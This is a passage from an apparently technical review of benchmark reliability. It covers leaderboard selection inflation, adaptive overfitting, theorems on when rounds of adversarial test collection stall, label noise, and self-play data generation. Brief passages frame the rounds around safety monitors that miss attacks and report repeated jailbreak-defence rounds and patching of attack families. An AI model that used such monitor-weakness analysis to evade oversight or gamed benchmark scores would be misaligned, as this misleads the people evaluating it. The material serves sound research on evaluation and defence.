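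### Private testing on a live leaderboard

On a public leaderboard, some teams may have more chances to select a good score than others. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having users vote between two anonymous answers to the same prompt, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some providers could test several private variants of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models, Meta had 43. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

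Their estimates of the resulting inflation are inconsistent. In one place they report a gain of about 100 rating points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from simulations in which some variants really are better than others, so part of the gain comes from selecting a better model rather than from luck.

Singh and colleagues separated the two with a small experiment on the live site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. If a provider submitted 27 identical models with that margin, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between,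 but the higher-rated version may also have been better.

Arena's operators disputed the paper, arguing that every provider could submit models for testing, so a provider that chose to submit fewer had not been treated unfairly. This addresses the complaint about unequal access but not the statistical one, since the winner's curse remains even if every provider tests the same number of models. New votes after release would gradually reduce the part of the selected model's score that came from luck.

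The 20-point inflation came only from best-of-k selection and is far from the worst case. It still moved models past their competitors because many of them had nearly equal ratings.

### Similar models

Mania and colleagues proposed that reuse does little harm because researchers submit similar models. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. This happened on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the classifiers had made their mistakes independently.

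Similarity between models reduces the effect of luck, because two classifiers' scores can differ only through images that exactly one of them gets right. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the score gap between two equally accurate classifiers has a standard deviation of 0.17 points if exactly one is right on 15% of images, and 0.28 points if that share is 38%. Mania and colleagues calculated that similarity roughly quadruples the number of models researchers can score reliably on ImageNet when they choose all the models in advance. But the margin of error depends on the logarithm of that number, so a factor of four hardly changes it.

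Similarity among submissions doesn't prevent an adaptive attack either. Suppose an analyst starts with one good binary classifier and submits thousands of variants, each with its answers flipped on a random 1% of items. Any two variants agree on about 98% of items. Each item is flipped in fewer variants than in the original attack, but each exact score also contains less noise from other items. These effects cancel, so the analyst can identify the helpful flips about as well as before. Mania and colleagues prove a theorem that covers adaptive analysts, but it assumes that a limited set of models resembles everything the analyst might submit, including the final combination. Comparing 66 published classifiers can't establish that this assumption holds.

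### Many classes

Feldman and colleagues' explanation concerns the number of classes in the test rather than the analyst. With 1,000 possible labels, a random guess is nearly always wrong, so its score gives little information about the right answer. They proved that the worst-case gain from k queries on n items with m classes is at most of order max(√(k/(mn)), k/n), ignoring logarithms. For 1,000 queries on ImageNet's 50,000 images, this formula gives about 2 points, compared with 10 for a binary test of the same size.

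Schröder and colleagues found weaker adaptive overfitting on datasets with more than two classes, as this explanation predicts, but it was still significant on 16 of those 19 datasets. Having many classes also can't explain why Kaggle's binary competitions showed little overfitting, and it doesn't remove the winner's curse. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, inflation was similar on the ten-class MNIST-1D and the binary MRPC, whose test sets were about the same size.

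### Forgetting and anchoring

The majority-vote attack gives equal weight to every score the analyst has received. Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt argued in 2019 that people don't weigh results equally. People may give old results less weight than recent ones, or anchor on early results and change their minds less and less. As Mania and colleagues summarise the work, the guarantees improve if the analyst can't make arbitrary use of answers from the distant past.

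An analyst who could combine only the last 20 scores on a 10,000-item binary test would raise the majority vote's accuracy to about 51.4%, no matter how many models were scored earlier. But a researcher who has forgotten a score may still keep the code change it led to. If every accepted change stays in the program, the code retains information from the forgotten scores.

Bayesian optimization partly tests whether forgetting limits the damage, because it uses its whole history of scores. It did overfit adaptively, but on the census data by a few points at most, compared with 21 in the worst case. Forgetting therefore can't be the main reason ordinary tuning does so little damage.

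### Short descriptions

A better explanation is that most searches can't produce the models that would overfit badly. Schröder and colleagues' optimizer chose from a fixed menu of standard components, such as three methods for filling in missing values and 17 classifiers. The menu allows nearly 10,000 combinations, before counting hyperparameter settings, but it doesn't include a majority vote over random classifiers that are flipped according to their scores. Recht and colleagues similarly suggested that deep learning researchers can reach only a small share of all possible models because they train networks on a fixed training set with standard methods.

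Sanjeev Arora and Yi Zhang turned this idea into an estimate called Rip van Winkle's Razor (2021). They imagine an expert who has slept since the test set was created, and so knows the field as it was then but nothing that researchers have since learned from the test scores. A model's description length is the number of bits this expert needs to reproduce it. If 500 bits are enough, the description-length bound gives a margin of 5.9 percentage points on ImageNet's 50,000 images, however many models researchers scored along the way.

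The bound is still wider than the overfitting that replications found, so it explains why there was no disaster but not why the damage was so small. The estimate also depends on a judgement about what the expert already knew. If a design became standard because it scored well on the test set, its description has to count towards the total, even though every researcher now takes it for granted.

### What an optimizer need not share

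The number of classes and the number of test items protect a test set no matter who submits models. The other explanations depend on the analyst to different degrees. Forgetting offers no protection against an automated optimizer, which can store every score. People tend to ignore submissions that fail to beat the current best, which Blum and Hardt compared to an informal version of their Ladder. But an optimizer can learn from failed submissions as easily as from successful ones, unless the organiser hides the scores of the failed ones.

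Models are similar partly because of researchers' habits and partly because researchers share tools. An AI agent that starts from the same libraries and pretrained models as everyone else will probably produce similar models at first, but if its search rewards any gain in the score, nothing in the search keeps later models similar.

Whether a solution has a short description depends on what the optimizer is allowed to build. A hyperparameter search can only choose from predefined options, while an agent that writes code can add thousands of constants, special cases for particular kinds of item, or an ensemble of everything it has tried. Bertran and colleagues have tested whether agents' solutions nevertheless fit into short prompts.

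A larger test set reduces the effect of luck, but adaptive search still overfits more than random search. On the census data, the configurations that Bayesian optimization chose overfitted 1.1 times as much as those that random search chose when the validation set had 100 items, and 3.3 times as much when it had 5,000.

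## Do repeated rounds of adversarial test collection keep improving models?

The organiser of a dynamic benchmark changes the test items instead of limiting the feedback. Builders train their next models on the errors annotators collected, hoping that each round exposes weaknesses earlier rounds missed and that models keep improving.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that three rounds of adversarial test collection can cut a small error rate to a much smaller one, but that any number of additional rounds may not reduce it any further.

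### The path model

Their main model, the path dynamic benchmark, has two distributions. The target distribution contains every item that matters, in its true proportions. The starting distribution comes from ordinary data collection and may underweight some important kinds of item. The rounds run as follows.

1. Builders train a model on the current distribution.
2. Annotators find the items in the target distribution that this model gets wrong.
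3. The organiser mixes this batch of errors with the starting distribution and all earlier batches. In the simplest version, each part has equal weight.
4. Builders train the next model on the mixture, and the process repeats.

In round 4, for example, a quarter of the weight is on the starting distribution and a quarter on each of the three batches of errors found so far. At the end, all the models vote on each item. The benchmark succeeds if this majority vote has a low error rate on the target distribution.

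Whatever mixture the builders face, they find a model whose error rate on it is at most ε, the training error level. If the starting and target distributions are the same, the first model already has an error rate of at most ε on the target. The later rounds are meant to reduce the error rate well below ε, because a monitor that is wrong on only 1% of transcripts could still be wrong on every example of the one attack its builders most wanted to catch.

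The formal model makes three generous assumptions. It uses whole distributions instead of samples, which amounts to infinite data. Annotators find every error the current classifier makes, whereas real annotators find only the errors they think of. Some classifier available to the builders labels everything correctly, though the label-noise theorem later drops this assumption. If rounds can stall even under these assumptions, the organiser of a real benchmark has no reason to expect better, but a guarantee of improvement under them may not hold for real benchmarks.

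The theorems on adaptive queries are about whether scores are accurate, while the path model is about whether models improve. The path model has no finite samples, so it has no overfitting gap. A benchmark can help models improve but measure them inaccurately, or the reverse. For example, the items from a round are a poor basis for a population score, because the model that annotators were trying to fool gets 0% on its own errors, however good it is.

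### Three rounds with perfect training

Suppose first that ε is zero, so the builders' models get everything in the mixture right. If the starting distribution covered every kind of item, the first monitor would be perfect. Suppose instead that the starting distribution contains only English transcripts, and that the first monitor is wrong on 6% of the target distribution, with all of its errors on transcripts in other languages.

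Annotators add that 6% to the mixture, and the second monitor gets all of it right. It may still be wrong about transcripts outside the mixture, including some that the first monitor got right, so annotators add those errors too. Each later monitor gets these added transcripts right, so no two monitors share an error. A majority vote of three monitors is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so the vote is perfect after three rounds.

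The newest model on its own has no such guarantee. Every model with an error rate above 5% adds more than 5% of the target distribution to the mixture, so there can be at most 20 such models, but the latest model could be one of them. A builder who picked a model at random from the sequence would need 200 rounds to be 90% sure that its error rate was 5% or less.

### Three rounds with imperfect training

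Now suppose ε is positive and the starting and target distributions are the same. Call the first three models A, B and C.

Model A is wrong on at most ε of the population. Model B trains on a mixture that is half population and half A's errors, and its error rate on the whole mixture is at most ε. Even if all of B's mistakes fell in one half, its error rate there would be at most 2ε, so this bound holds for both the population and A's errors. Model C trains on equal parts population, A's errors and B's errors, so by the same reasoning its error rate on each part is at most 3ε.

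The fraction of items that two models both get wrong is the earlier model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that the later model repeats.

| Pair of models | Earlier model's error rate, at most | Share of those errors repeated, at most | Both wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | ε | 2ε | 2ε² |
| A and C | ε | 3ε | 3ε² |
| B and C | 2ε | 3ε | 6ε² |

The vote is wrong only where at least one pair is wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of the last column:

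$$2\varepsilon^2 + 3\varepsilon^2 + 6\varepsilon^2 = 11\varepsilon^2$$

If ε is 1%, this is 0.11%, about nine times lower than the error rate that a single round guarantees.

Three models with independent errors would do even better, with a majority vote that is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But training three models on the same data doesn't guarantee independent errors, and all three might miss the same 1%. Collecting the errors forces the models to make different mistakes.

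The 11ε² guarantee applies only to the vote. C alone might be wrong on 3% of the population, compared with 1% for A. In general, the model from round t can have an error rate as high as tε under the proof, because the starting distribution makes up only 1/t of its training mixture. A builder who deploys only the newest model therefore has a guarantee that weakens with every round.

If the starting distribution differs from the target, the bound becomes 11ε² + 8εd, where d measures the distance between the two distributions. Any two models the builders could produce may disagree more often under one distribution than under the other, and d is the largest such difference over all pairs. With ε = 1% and d = 5%, the vote's error rate is at most 0.51%, and most of that bound comes from the mismatch. By comparison, a single model trained on the starting distribution could have an error rate as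 high as 6% on the target.

### Why later rounds can stall

Three rounds turn an error of order ε into one of order ε², but Shirali and colleagues proved that the path design can't guarantee a further reduction to order ε³ with more rounds. For any number of rounds from three upwards, they constructed a population and a sequence of models that obey all the rules, yet the models' vote still has an error rate of at least ε²/8. This limit holds whatever weights the organiser gives to the batches and to the models in the vote.

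With ε = 1%, the construction has a population of 80,000 equally likely items. Every model gets one particular item, the core item, wrong. Each model also gets 199 other items wrong, and in the first 200 rounds these are all items that no earlier model missed.

All these models are within the builders' allowance:

- A model's 200 errors are 0.25% of the population.
- It shares only the core item with each earlier batch, and that item is one of 200 in the batch, or 0.5%.
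- Its error rate on any mixture of these parts is therefore at most 0.5%, whatever their weights, and the allowance is 1%.

Annotators report the core item in every round, but always alongside 199 new items. It therefore never makes up more than 0.5% of the mixture, and builders never have to learn it. The organiser cannot weight this item separately because the weights apply to whole batches.

After 200 rounds, the construction reuses old models, which produces forgetting. The mixture now contains the errors of 200 different models, so at least one model's errors make up no more than 0.5% of the weight. The next model can repeat all of that model's errors. Doing so adds at most 0.5% to its error rate, and the core item elsewhere adds another 0.5%, which together just fit the allowance. Annotators had reported the old errors and later models had corrected them, but they can return because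 they now carry so little weight in the mixture. The same thing can happen in every later round, so the sequence never has to end.

Every model is wrong about the core item, so every possible vote among them is wrong too. The core item makes up one in 80,000 of the population, or 0.00125%, which is exactly ε²/8.

This proves only that rounds can stall. The proof chooses each model's mistakes so that the error on the core item persists, which ordinary training does not set out to do. On the same 80,000 items, another sequence that follows the same rules could reach zero error in three rounds. The theorem rules out any guarantee better than order ε² that is based only on the path design and a training error of ε.

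The two bounds also differ by a factor of 88. For ε = 1%, the upper bound is 0.11% and the lower bound is 0.00125%. Part of the gap arises because the table counts each model's full error allowance several times. Counting it only once lowers the upper bound from 11ε² to 6ε² and the factor to 48. Three rounds are optimal only in the sense that no number of rounds can guarantee a higher power of ε. Later rounds could still reduce the error by a large factor without contradicting the theorem.

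The construction needs a class of models flexible enough to label those 80,000 items in every possible way, but Shirali and colleagues got the same limit with a very simple class. In that class, the items lie on a line and a model can change its labels only within two intervals. This version also requires the starting distribution to rank the items from least to most likely in the same order as the target.

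With equal weights, each batch makes up 1/t of the mixture in round t, so a model can get an entire old batch wrong and still keep its error within ε only once t reaches 1/ε. That takes 100 rounds if ε is 1% and 20 if it is 5%. Shirali and colleagues knew of no real study with more than 20 rounds. Over so few rounds, forgetting whole batches is a risk mainly when training is fairly inaccurate, whereas a core too small to learn could stall progress from the start.

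Repeated rounds can keep improving a model if repairs last. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a defender who repeatedly searches for attacks and patches them. There are finitely many families of attacks, and one successful patch protects against a whole family. Patches may fail, as long as a failed patch leaves earlier protection in place. If each round has at least a 20% chance of finding an attack from a given unpatched family, and half of the patches work, the defender is protected against that family within ten rounds on average. Failed patches therefore slow the defender but don't prevent eventual success. The path model doesn't guarantee that repairs last, because builders train a new model each time and only the weights in the mixture preserve what earlier models had learned.

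### What happened in simulations

Shirali and colleagues simulated the path model on two existing datasets, CIFAR-10 and a random subset of 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, to see whether stalling also occurs in cases not constructed to cause it. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

The researchers first trained a base network on each dataset and kept only the items it classified correctly. Its accuracy on the training data was 73% for CIFAR-10 and 68% for SNLI. This filtering guaranteed that a perfect classifier existed, namely the base network. The remaining items served as both the starting and the target distribution, so there was no sampling error. In each run, the researchers trained a new network of the same design, raised the weight of the items it got wrong, trained another, and took a majority vote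 of all the networks so far. Because every label was known, the program could find every error, as a perfect annotator would.

On both CIFAR-10 (100 runs) and SNLI (50 runs), the vote's average error levelled off above zero, although zero error was attainable. The SNLI results fluctuated more from round to round.

They also checked whether the bad runs resembled the construction in their proof, where the errors that models share are the errors of the majority vote. For each run, they took pairs of early networks and measured how many of their shared mistakes, as a proportion, were also mistakes of the majority vote. On CIFAR-10, this proportion over the first four rounds had a correlation of 0.46 with the vote's error after 25 rounds, accounting for about a fifth of the variation between runs. On SNLI, the proportion over the first six rounds had a correlation of 0.68 with the final error,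 accounting for almost half of the variation. The vote's own error at the same early stage did not correlate significantly with its final error on either dataset.

That last result seems to conflict with another of their conclusions. The spread between runs stayed about the same from round to round, and they inferred that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad. If this were true from the beginning, early error would predict final error. It could be true of later rounds at most.

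The plateaus show that a vote can stop improving without anyone choosing its mistakes, but they don't show that forgetting is the cause. Ordinary training failures could also keep the vote's error above zero. The networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and a new network of that size may not find the perfect classifier even when one exists. Shirali and colleagues reported no comparison with a vote of the same number of networks trained on unweighted data. Such a comparison would show how much the rounds contributed and whether the vote levels off without them.

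### Rounds that collect bad labels

The results so far assume that every item has a correct label that some model could learn. In practice, annotators disagree, and some items have no clear answer. Shirali and colleagues represented this by assigning labels by coin toss to a share ν of the population, while the rest kept correct labels. The starting and target distributions are again the same, and ε now measures how far a model's error rate is above the lowest achievable rate.

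No model can predict a coin toss, so every model gets half of the randomly labelled items wrong, which is ν/2 of the population. In round t it gets at most tε of the population wrong on the correctly labelled items, by the same argument as before. The share of random labels among the errors that annotators collect in that round is therefore at least

$$\frac{\nu/2}{\nu/2 + t\varepsilon}$$

Suppose that 10% of the population has random labels and ε is 1%. In the first round, the items with random labels contribute 5 percentage points of error and all others contribute at most 1, so at least 83% of the collected errors are on items with random labels. The second training mixture is half population and half collected errors, so at least 47% of it has random labels. The table continues the calculation.

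| Round | Random labels in the training mixture, at least | Random labels among the errors collected, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 83% |
| 2 | 47% | 71% |
| 3 | 55% | 63% |
| 4 | 57% | 56% |
| 11 | 48% | 31% |
| 21 | 37% | 19% |

The published theorem is the general form of this result. If ν is larger than ε, the randomly labelled items make up at least a constant fraction of the mixture for a number of rounds proportional to ν/ε. The guaranteed fraction falls in later rounds because the models are allowed more mistakes on ordinary items, which could dilute the randomly labelled ones. The theorem is stronger than the stalling theorem in one respect, because it holds for every possible sequence of models, not just one constructed in a proof.

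As items with random labels take up more of the mixture, the correctly labelled items carry less weight, so builders can neglect them without exceeding ε. By round 4, mistakes on ordinary items could make a model wrong on up to 4% of the population, compared with 1% in round 1. The theorem shows only that this deterioration is possible.

Better training makes the concentration of bad labels worse. If only 2% of labels are random, they make up at least 17% of the errors from the first round when ε is 5%, at least 50% when ε is 1%, and at least 91% when ε is 0.1%. A benchmark that now collects mostly real weaknesses may therefore collect mostly bad labels as models improve.

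### Bad labels in real benchmarks

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this kind of concentration in a single round of selection. People have checked the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images twice since the original labelling, so it is possible to count how many of the images that models get wrong have a wrong label. (A wrong label is not a coin toss, but it has the same effect. A model that recognises the image correctly receives a mark for failure.)

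The more recent check found that 11.1% of all the labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among the images that one standard network misclassifies, and to 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison get wrong. Those 1,892 include about a fifth of all wrongly labelled images, but fewer than one in 50 of the correctly labelled ones. A benchmark builder would hope to find correctly labelled images of a single object for which no classifier names anything actually present, but only 11% of the 1,892 fit that description.

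Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels disagree with the most common human answer. But the most accurate classifiers Guo tested make so few real mistakes that the strictest selections left just 13 to 36 images, and about half of those had wrong labels.

Published benchmarks have the same problem. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a model failed to classify in any of 324 crops. Half of the benchmark comes from ImageNet, and of the ImageNet images that Guo could check, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers.

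Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, chosen partly because the models of the time failed them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check every question with help from models. They confirmed 668 questions as originally released, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version. It is unclear how much of the noise came from selecting questions that models failed, because nobody measured the error rate among the candidate questions, and questions at the edge of expert knowledge are hard to check however they are selected.

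Repeated searches for unsafe behaviour can also leave ambiguous cases. In *ARES* (2026), the rate at which an automated search found failures in a language model fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after one round of repairs. Many of the remaining failures were cases where the line between helpful and harmful is subjective.

The theorem assumes that everything annotators collect goes into the mixture, and an organiser can avoid the problem by checking items first. ImageNet-A also consists of images that a network misclassified, but people kept only those that clearly showed a single object. One annotator, who saw no model output, found wrong labels on 10% of a sample of ImageNet-A, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. AdVQA consists of questions about images that a model answered wrongly, and its makers removed those that annotators considered invalid. Its official answers are in dispute 10.5%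 of the time, compared with 19.2% for an ordinary dataset of the same kind.

Checking the labels can leave very few items, though. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong and kept only those that, according to both relabellings, showed the labelled class and nothing else. That left 444 images, fewer than a tenth of the original selection. A separate group of 36 models scored 22% on all 5,735 and 44% on the 444, so the verified images were still hard.

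## Can other round designs get past the stall, and what did real rounds show?

In the path design, extra rounds can't guarantee an error below order ε², because every new model may make the same small mistake. Shirali and colleagues also analysed a design with a better guarantee. It treats three rounds as a single step and runs that step three times.

1. Builders and annotators run three rounds of the path design. Call the majority vote of the three models V1.
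2. Annotators collect V1's errors, and the organiser mixes them with the starting distribution. Three more rounds from this mixture give a second vote, V2.
3. The organiser adds V2's errors to the mixture, and another three rounds give V3.
4. The final label for each item is the majority vote of V1, V2 and V3.

This is a hierarchical benchmark of depth two, for its two layers of voting, and width three.

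### What nine rounds guarantee

Suppose again that the starting and target distributions are the same, so V1 is wrong on at most 11ε² of the population. The models behind V2 train on mixtures that give V1's errors a half, a third and a quarter of the weight, so they repeat at most a fraction 2ε, 3ε and 4ε of those errors, respectively. V2 therefore repeats at most the sum of these fractions, 9ε, and V1 and V2 are both wrong on at most 99ε³ of the population. The same reasoning gives 132ε³ for V1 and V3, and 312ε³ for V2 and V3. As with three rounds, the final vote's error rate is at most the sum of the three pairwise bounds, 543ε³.

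| Training error level ε | Three rounds, at most 11ε² | Nine rounds, at most 543ε³ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |
| 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.00005% |

When ε is above about 2%, the guarantee for nine rounds is weaker than the guarantee for three. At 1%, the six extra rounds only halve the bound. The constants are loose, as they were for three rounds, but they matter for the claim that the hierarchy beats the path design. The path design can stall at ε²/8, and the nine-round bound of 543ε³ is smaller than that only if ε is below 0.023%.

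One layer of voting reduces an error of ε to order ε², but a second layer doesn't square it again to ε⁴, because annotators look for errors in the target distribution, where V1's errors are very rare. If the first model behind V2 repeats one of them, that item is one among thousands of the model's errors, so it has little effect on what the next two models learn. V2 can therefore repeat a share ε of V1's errors, whereas reaching ε⁴ would require a share of order ε².

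Shirali and colleagues proved that this can happen. For ε = 1%, their construction has two million equally likely items. Each of the nine models gets 10,000 items wrong, each of the three votes gets 100 wrong, and all three votes are wrong on one item. The final error rate is one in two million, or ε³/2, whatever weights the organiser chooses.

An organiser could avoid this by retesting every new model on the stored errors and giving extra weight to any that recur. Annotators would in effect report errors in the proportions of the current mixture. The three-round theorem would apply to each layer in turn, and the bound would be of order ε⁴.

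The hierarchy already takes nine rounds of annotation, by Shirali and colleagues' count. Its three groups have to run one after another, since annotators working in parallel might find the same errors. A third layer would take 27 rounds, more than in any study Shirali and colleagues knew of.

### Letting the model carry the errors forward

In an appendix, Shirali and colleagues consider a design that stores annotators' findings in the model instead of the dataset. The model is a running score for each item, and its sign gives the label. In each round, annotators find items where the score is wrong or too close to zero. Builders train a classifier on those items alone and add a multiple of its output to the score.

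This is close to boosting, the family of methods that includes AdaBoost. With a suitable step size, the score converges to the correct labels, so the process can't stall. But the bound on the remaining error is of order |X|/t² after t rounds, where |X| is the number of possible items. For the 10<sup>400</sup> possible texts of 100 words, the bound is useless until about round 10<sup>200</sup>.

A version that follows AdaBoost more closely is much faster. It multiplies an item's weight by a constant factor whenever the newest classifier gets it wrong, and lowers the weight when the classifier gets it right. After t rounds,

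$$\text{error rate} \le e^{-(1-2\varepsilon)^2 t/2}$$

With ε = 1%, this falls below 0.00125%, the level at which the path design can stall, after 24 rounds. Under AdaBoost's rule, the core item from the stalling proof would gain weight each time a model got it wrong, until builders couldn't ignore it.

AdaBoost normally runs on a fixed dataset, where a computer can reweight every item. A benchmark organiser would have to reweight the whole target distribution, including items nobody has written down. This requires summing over all possible items and sampling from the target in its true proportions. Collecting whatever annotators think will fool a model doesn't make either possible.

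### What human annotators achieved

Researchers ran real rounds before this theory existed, using BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of the task used in SNLI. Annotators received a passage and a label for how a sentence should relate to it, then tried to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misjudge. Other people then checked the sentences that fooled the model.

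In round 1, 18.3% of the sentences fooled the model and passed the check. This fell to 8.1% in round 2 and was 8.6% in round 3. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, and the round 3 rate on Wikipedia passages was 6.9%. The researchers also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after round 1, so the new data doesn't account for all of the first drop.

The results for BERT alone isolate the effect of the data better. Each test set contains only items that round's model answered incorrectly, and random guessing would score 33%.

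| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% |

The first batch of adversarial data helped BERT mainly on the round 1 test, and the second helped about equally on the tests from rounds 1 and 2. The last batch added almost 13 points on the round 3 test and nothing on the round 1 test. Accuracy on the ordinary items in SNLI barely changed.

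In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarially collected data is better than ordinary data. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages, either with a bonus for fooling a particular model or with no model present. They then trained separate models on each group's questions, using the same number from each.

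Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests. One test used questions that other researchers had collected to fool RoBERTa. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT answered 21.9% of them exactly right, compared with 12.8% for one trained on ordinary questions. On 12 datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions mostly worked better. It gave BERT significantly better results on nine of the 12, by more than ten points on six of those nine.

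The adversarial questions were also less varied in some respects. The ordinary validation set had 148 questions beginning with "when", compared with 50 in the set that fooled BERT, probably because BERT was good at dates. Models usually did better when trained on a random sample of all the adversarial group's questions, including failed attacks that the model under attack had answered correctly, than on successful attacks alone. The path model's annotators pass on only errors, but this experiment suggests that a real organiser should keep the failed attacks too.

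A single round can't show whether the disadvantage lasts. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds, collecting 550 new sentences per round with each of three methods. Workers wrote without a model, against a model that never changed, or against one retrained after every round. To make so many rounds affordable, the study used only ten passages. Experts wrote the test set of about 980 items on the same passages, without trying to fool a model.

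For the first four rounds, training on data written without a model gave the highest accuracy. The gains from that data then levelled off, while adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on data written against the updated model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on data written without a model. The first model's accuracy was 84.4%, which puts the second at about 79%. Training on data written against the unchanging model gave a result between those two, and people scored 93.2%. Workers fooled the unchanging model at a fairly constant rate, but fooled the updated one less and less often.

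The benefit carried over to a different model, ALBERT, but was smaller there. ALBERT reached 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with data from the unchanging loop and 85.8% with data from the updated one. The benefit did not carry over to other kinds of text, as all three RoBERTa models did about as well on two outside test sets as the model they started from.

### Twenty useful rounds and a stall after three

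These results are consistent with the theorem that the path design may stall after three rounds. The theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect annotators, whereas Wallace and colleagues' workers wrote 55 sentences per passage in each round, and many of those did not fool the model. All 20 rounds together may have covered less than one round does in the theory.

The best model after 20 rounds was wrong on 15.6% of the test items. If ε were that large, the three-round guarantee would be an error of 27%, which is no help, while the stalling construction would leave an error of only 0.3%. Most of the improvement in the experiment therefore came at error rates far above the level where the theorem predicts a stall. Wallace and colleagues stopped at 20 rounds because validation accuracy was levelling off, but a plateau near 16% error isn't evidence for the theorem.

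The two works also define success differently. Shirali and colleagues study how low the error of a vote among models is guaranteed to go, while Wallace and colleagues compare single models trained on different data. Adversarial rounds can therefore beat ordinary data collection and still level off. The theorem covers only the worst case, so models may keep improving in some sequences of rounds.

### Rounds written by language models

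Language models can now write the adversarial items, which makes rounds much cheaper. Usually one model, the challenger, writes questions and another, the solver, trains on them. The challenger then trains against the improved solver, and the cycle repeats.

R-Zero (2025) rewards the challenger most when half of the solver's attempts at a question agree on one answer. It has no answer key, so it uses the solver's most common answer as the label. In *R-Diverse* (2026), Li, He and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds on a four-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% after three rounds, then fell back towards its starting level.

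The R-Diverse paper traces R-Zero's decline to repetition. R-Zero penalises similar wording within a batch of questions, but its challenger returned to problems from earlier rounds and rewrote the same problem with different details, such as cars and wheels in place of chickens and rabbits. R-Diverse keeps a record of earlier questions and converts each question into a short program to detect and penalise new questions that need the same solution. It also draws 30% of the solver's training data from earlier rounds. With these changes, accuracy was 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five.

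A challenger can also stop the solver's progress without repeating questions. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gives the example of long multiplication. Whenever the solver improves, the challenger can add digits until accuracy falls back to the level that earns the highest reward. The questions are new and hard in every round, but the solver learns only multiplication. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), most existing methods reward questions only for their difficulty to the solver, so question quality declines and learning levels off.

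Wrong labels are another danger when no person checks the items. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the challenger writes small programs, a computer runs them to get the true answers, and a filter decides which items enter the training data. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that this kind of training collapses by default if either the filter or the link to true answers fails.

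Formal mathematics provides reliable labels because Lean can check every proof. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), the benchmark grew harder as the agents improved, while a separate test set stayed fixed. The share of test problems solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1% over 15 generations. Agents that evolved against an unchanging benchmark did worse. Progress was uneven, and an agent from generation 2 had already reached 38.9%.

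Other experiments were shorter, and their results depended partly on model size. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, smaller models levelled off within five rounds, while one with three billion parameters was still improving. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents, most of the gain came early in the first round. The second round still helped both models tested, but later results varied with size.

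*EvoVid* (2026) tested each solver on the questions from every round, which shows whether it forgets. Over three rounds of questions about videos, accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 33% to 38%, and accuracy on the third round's rose from 13.5% to 22%. The solvers therefore kept what they had learned while the questions became harder. But with 300 questions per round, most differences between successive solvers are within the margin of error.

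Safety training shows a similar early gain. *EvoDefense* (2026) repeatedly adapts a language model's defences against prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. For most models, the biggest improvement came between the first and second rounds, and results levelled off after two to five rounds. Further rounds sometimes made results slightly worse. For example, one automated attack succeeded against Qwen-7B-chat 4.4% of the time after two rounds and 6.6% after five.

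## What can still be overfitted when test items are generated on demand?

People and language models need time to find adversarial items, but a generator can produce a new test in seconds, so an organiser can score every submission on items nobody has seen. Most generators fill in templates. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made 100 templates from school mathematics questions. In one, about somebody peeling and sautéing food, the program picks the name, the food and the numbers, then calculates the answer.

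An analyst can still overfit to a generator's templates and the rules for filling them in, which stay the same when the items change. Two papers draw broader conclusions from the changing items. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), a library of more than 100 generators for language models, lists an end to memorisation concerns among its advantages, because no two items are identical. *EnigmaForge* (2026), which generates puzzles hidden in stories, draws a similar conclusion about secrecy: "Nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed."

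### What fresh items guarantee

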